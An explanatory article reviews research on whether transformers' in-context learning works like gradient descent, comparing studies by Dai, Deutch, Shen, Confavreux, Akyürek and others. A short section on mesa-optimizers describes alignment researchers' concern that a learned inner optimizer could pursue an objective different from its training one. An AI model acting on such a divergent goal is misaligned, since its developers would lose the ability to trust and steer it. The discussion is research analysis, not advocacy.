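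In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain why training would settle on the worse-scoring predictor as a trade-off between error and complexity. A predictor that memorises has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while ridge regression stays the same size. They modelled a transformer's output as a weighted mix of the two predictions, with weights that depend on each predictor's error and complexity and on the amount of training. With three adjustable numbers and no access to the network's weights, the model predicted the transformer's outputs almost perfectly in regression and in two other kinds of task.

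With an intermediate number of tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers first generalised and later went back to memorising. On this account, the switch happens because longer training gives small differences in error more weight. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a related split in a simplified model, where the test error rose during training with 10 training tasks but fell steadily with 100.

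Both of Wurgaft and colleagues' predictors describe what a transformer outputs, but not how it computes that output. A transformer could compute ridge regression with a matrix inverse, a Newton-like method or many gradient steps. Their account also suggests that the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues may depend partly on the length of training. The time before a transformer goes back to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, so a model that seems to have settled on ridge regression may not have trained long enough to switch back.

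## Tests on pretrained language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that a GPT model learns from its prompt by implicitly fine-tuning itself. They posted the paper in December 2022, within a month of Akyürek's, and tested models trained on ordinary text instead of regression problems.

Dai and colleagues also meant something different by gradient descent than Akyürek and von Oswald, who proposed that a transformer fits a small inner model. Dai and colleagues proposed that the examples act on the language model itself, as if they had changed the weights of its attention layers. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call Dai's version the strong version of the claim and warn that using one name for both ideas can cause confusion.

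### Attention rewritten as fine-tuning

The argument starts from a layer with weights W₀ that gradient descent trains on a series of inputs xᵢ. Each step adds the product of an error signal eᵢ and the input, so the trained layer's output for a new input x is

(W₀ + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ)x = W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The last term is linear self-attention applied to the error signals, much as in von Oswald's construction. Dai and colleagues ran this rewriting in reverse. They dropped the softmax step and separated out what attention collects from the examples in the prompt:

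Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

Here q comes from the query, kᵢ (the key) determines how strongly the query attends to token i, and vᵢ (the value) is what that token passes on. Dai and colleagues treat the matrix in brackets on the right as a change to the layer's weights, and they call the values "meta-gradients".

But gradient descent requires the values to be error signals, and the algebra doesn't ensure that they are. If two tokens have keys 1 and 2 and values 7 and −1, the bracket equals 7·1 − 1·2 = 5. That changes a weight, but it needn't lower the error on any example. The later formula by Dherin and colleagues has the same limitation.

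The case rests mostly on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example, and changed only the weights that produce keys and values. They then list the data, the order and the focus on attention as properties that the two methods share, although they had designed the comparison that way.

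They also compared the results:

- **Predictions.** Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
- **Attention outputs.** Both methods changed these vectors in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.19 in the smaller model and about 0.22 in the larger one, against roughly 0 for random changes.
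- **Attention scores.** The smaller model's scores within the query resembled those from in-context learning more after fine-tuning (0.44) than before it (0.34).

The overlap in predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because in-context learning was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. In-context learning correctly answered 91.8% of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected, about the share expected from its overall accuracy. A gap of nearly 19 points is also odd for two methods that are supposed to be the same. Random changes are an easy baseline to beat, since any two changes that push a model toward giving a valid label may have something in common.

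Dai and colleagues also built an attention layer with an added term modelled on momentum, a standard improvement to gradient descent. This layer raised the average accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But they say the term gives recent tokens more weight, which earlier work had shown to help language models, so the gain can be explained without gradient descent.

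### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each vector to length 1 before subtracting the original. If two unrelated random changes each double a vector's length, scaling the results back to length 1 halves the original component in both. Both changes then appear to include the same reduction of the original vector, and their similarity comes out at 0.25 instead of 0. Without the scaling, the model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

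The measure for attention scores had a different problem. It compared the scores themselves and not how they had changed, so fine-tuning that barely altered the model could still do well. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead, and added a better baseline: networks of the same design with random weights, which can't learn in context at all. These are the averages over the five datasets for which they report it:

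| Similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning | Trained model | Only embeddings and normalisation trained | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference for attention outputs, so the similarity that Dai and colleagues found there can't be evidence of a learned algorithm. The trained model had an advantage on attention scores, but it came from three of the five datasets.

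In-context learning also differs structurally from fine-tuning, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own guess at the next token and learns only from that guess. Averaged over all six datasets, the similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and that of attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. Both are still low, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out that the variant scored better only because it made larger updates.

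None of this touches the inner-model version of the claim, which doesn't predict that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning of the whole network.

### Shen and colleagues' case against both versions

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenged both versions of the claim and began by distinguishing two hypotheses. The first is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any transformer pretrained on unlabelled data and any well-defined task. The second is that, for a given task, some transformer weights exist that make the two equivalent. They assign Dai's claim to the first hypothesis and the work of Akyürek and von Oswald to the second, and argue that evidence for the second hardly supports the first.

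One reason is that researchers test regression-trained transformers on the same kind of task they were trained on, which isn't true of language models. Shen and colleagues consider it misleading to use the term "in-context learning" for both.

Shen and colleagues also compared the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with those in von Oswald's construction. The construction's key and query matrices have a few ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. At the size of LLaMA-7B, over 99.99% of the entries in those matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of the entries in the value matrix. They counted far fewer near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B.

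This is weaker evidence than it appears, because sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. A matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) is three-quarters zeros. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, both rows become (½, ½), with no zeros left, but the matrix still represents the same linear map. A language model could run the construction in rotated coordinates, and training does not favor the coordinates that make the matrices sparse.

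### Does the order of the examples matter?

The order of examples in a prompt affects a language model's output, whereas it makes no difference in full-batch gradient descent, which averages over all examples before each step. Shen and colleagues put eight examples from AGNews, a news-topic dataset, into LLaMA-7B's prompt in ten different orders, and the output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning.

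That rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, but Akyürek and colleagues had built a network that takes one example at a time. If the second example in the toy dataset is (2, 5) instead of (2, 4), no line through zero fits both examples. With the step size used earlier, their update then gives w = 1.12 in the original order and 1.10 in reverse, so the prediction for the query is 3.36 or 3.30.

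Shen and colleagues anticipated this objection and also tested SGD, which updates on a few examples at a time, and Adam. In-context learning was still more sensitive to order than either, and the same held for two other models, Qwen-7B and GPT-J. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes over the examples, measuring the effect of order every 20 passes, and the effect shrank as training went on. A transformer reads its prompt once, so the fairer comparison is with a single training pass, as in Dai's experiment, and order should matter most there. Deutch and colleagues also think sequential updates largely answer the argument from order sensitivity.

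### Comparing the outputs

In their main test, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples from four datasets: AGNews, SST-2 and two sets of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They compared accuracy, the ten most likely next tokens, and the probabilities of the tokens on both lists. They also fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, as a stand-in for an inner model.

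The outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning differed on all four datasets. With one example, some version of fine-tuning usually matched the accuracy of in-context learning, but it was a different version on each dataset. As examples were added, in-context learning improved faster. Fine-tuning on eight AGNews examples gave an accuracy of 42%, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompt helps the model recognise a task it has already learned something about, and that fine-tuning on a handful of examples does this badly.

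The study's own controls weaken the comparison of token lists. Most pairs of models fine-tuned at different learning rates or for different lengths of time also had little overlap in their lists. Since two models trained by gradient descent can overlap this little, low overlap with in-context learning can't show that in-context learning works in some other way.

The stand-in for the inner model is a bigger problem. In Akyürek's construction, the inner model is a handful of numbers in the activations, and fine-tuning the actual weights never reproduces an update to those numbers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models, and they conclude only that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Their case is strong against Dai's universal claim, which a single counterexample would disprove, but much weaker against the idea that some language models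 fit an inner model on some tasks.

### A linear task for a language model

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closer to Akyürek's setting by giving pretrained models a linear task. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line divides the pairs into two classes with nonsense labels, "Baz" and "Rud". The researchers gave Llama3-8B up to 200 examples of each class, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, then tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

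In-context learning and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but they made different mistakes. With few examples in the prompt, the model extended labels along rows and columns that contained numbers it had already seen. It also pulled the dividing line toward the diagonal, as if the question were which of the two numbers is larger. When the true line was at 30 degrees, the model's line was too steep, and at 60 degrees it was too shallow. This pull was weaker with fine-tuning. The same biases appeared in Qwen3-8B and in Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

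The activations also differed. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's activations fell into two opposite clusters, one for each label, while the prompted model's still varied from input to input.

Reordering the examples produced the most telling result. When the labels alternated (Baz, Rud, Baz, Rud), the model answered Baz to every query, including pairs that the prompt had labelled Rud. It was continuing the pattern regardless of the numbers. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. Sequential gradient descent is also sensitive to order, but the alternating prompts always ended with a Rud example, so a learner that gave recent examples more weight would lean toward Rud.

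Confavreux and colleagues conclude that these models use assumptions from pretraining to infer the task and do not run "literal gradient descent". The results with alternating labels support this well, at least for those prompts. The pull toward the diagonal is more ambiguous evidence, because if the model's early layers already encode which number is larger, an inner model fitted to their output by gradient descent would have the same bias. The difference in activations again comes from a comparison with real fine-tuning.

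Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial grammars using both methods. The models assigned similar probabilities to strings under either method when they had only partly learned a grammar, but the probabilities diverged as the models learned it better.

### Other mechanisms

Researchers have also found mechanisms in language models that don't look like gradient descent. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. This copying would account for the alternating labels. Models also form compact summaries of a task from the examples, called function vectors or task vectors. Adding one to the activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

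Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, tested a related idea by intervening in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model prompts whose examples shared a factual relation, and corrupted versions whose examples were inconsistent. Each activation vector in this model has 4,096 dimensions. Copying only 68 to 73 dimensions, in suitably chosen directions, from the clean run into the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the others restored none. When they inserted the activations for a different relation, the answers shifted toward that relation.

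Akyürek's probing experiment lacked this kind of causal test. The test locates information about the task but doesn't show how the model computed it from the examples. Tang and colleagues use ridge regression as a simplified theory of that step. So a task vector could in principle be the result of fitting an inner model.

### Why alignment researchers took notice

Von Oswald and colleagues called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, a term from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself searches for whatever scores best on some objective. Alignment researchers worry that this objective could differ from the one used in training. If GPT ran gradient descent inside its activations, it would seem to be the first real example of a mesa-optimizer.

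Some objected that very little in von Oswald's transformers could count as an objective. A general optimiser can work on a new objective, but the weights of von Oswald's layer hard-code the gradient of the squared error, so the layer would need different weights to minimise anything else. Others replied that the label fits the original definition, which doesn't require a system to seek power or plan ahead.

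Another objection was that most prompts don't resemble regression. A model that completes a list of countries and capitals already learned during pretraining that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The examples only show what kind of answer to give, so it is hard to say what the inner model would be fitting.

Von Oswald accepted much of this in an online reply. He agreed that his team understood the mechanism only in transformers made purely of self-attention, tried to limit the claim to the simple problems they had studied, and was looking for ways to test it in pretrained models. The team's follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), came closer to how language models train by using next-item prediction, but the sequences were still linear and artificial. As Deutch and colleagues summarise it, each item was a fixed matrix times the previous item, plus noise,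 and the linear transformers combined gradient descent with a step that rescales the data.

### Akyürek's statements and later work

Akyürek and colleagues had cautiously concluded that, "at least in the linear case", transformers "may work by rediscovering standard estimation algorithms". Akyürek spoke more broadly about large models in 2023, telling the reporter Zewe, "They don't just memorize these tasks. They can learn new tasks." Trying the experiments on large language models was still only a plan at the time.

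Vice's *Scientists Made a Mind-Bending Discovery About How AI Actually Works* correctly reported that the team had used smaller models and simpler tasks, not ChatGPT. A few paragraphs later, it described larger models as "internally creating and training smaller, simpler language models", but the inner model in the paper is a linear regression, not a language model.

Akyürek's next work on the subject, in 2024, used a task closer to language. He and his colleagues gave transformers strings from randomly generated artificial languages and found attention heads that compute n-gram statistics. These heads look up what followed the last few tokens when they appeared earlier in the prompt. If "a b" has appeared four times and "c" came next in three of them, such a head favours "c". This counting is much closer to what an induction head does than to gradient descent. Building n-gram heads into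 language models with 340 million parameters lowered their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 6.7%.

He then turned to actual gradient descent in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024). The team temporarily updated a model's weights on the examples in its prompt before it answered. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles, this raised accuracy to as much as six times that of fine-tuned baselines, and a model with 8 billion parameters reached 53%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, accuracy with ten examples rose from 50.5% to 57.8%.

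If in-context learning were equivalent to fine-tuning on the examples, also fine-tuning on them should have added little. The gains therefore count against Dai's version of the claim. But a language model could run a small inner model and still improve a lot from real weight updates, so the gains don't rule out an inner model.

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, let models take one gradient step for every 128 tokens they read. This lowered prediction loss by 5–8% in three models with softmax attention, but by less than 1% in models that include Gated DeltaNet layers, a form of linear attention. Saka argues that the linear-attention layers already make the adjustment that the gradient step would add. This is plausible because the update rule built into those layers is a form of gradient step on a squared error, and ordinary softmax models have no such built-in rule.

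Discussing test-time training in MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, Akyürek said that "genuine learning" is "something these models can't do on their own after they are shipped". This seems to contradict what he told Zewe, but he hasn't described it as a change of mind. The two statements may concern different things, since the later paper is about tasks structured unlike anything in training.

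In the abstract of his PhD thesis, *Inference-Time Learning Algorithms of Language Models* (2025), Akyürek restates the earlier results on linear regression and n-gram circuits. He also reports that pretrained models did much worse on altered versions of tasks they normally handled well. In the abstract, he neither extends the 2022 hypothesis to pretrained language models nor withdraws it.
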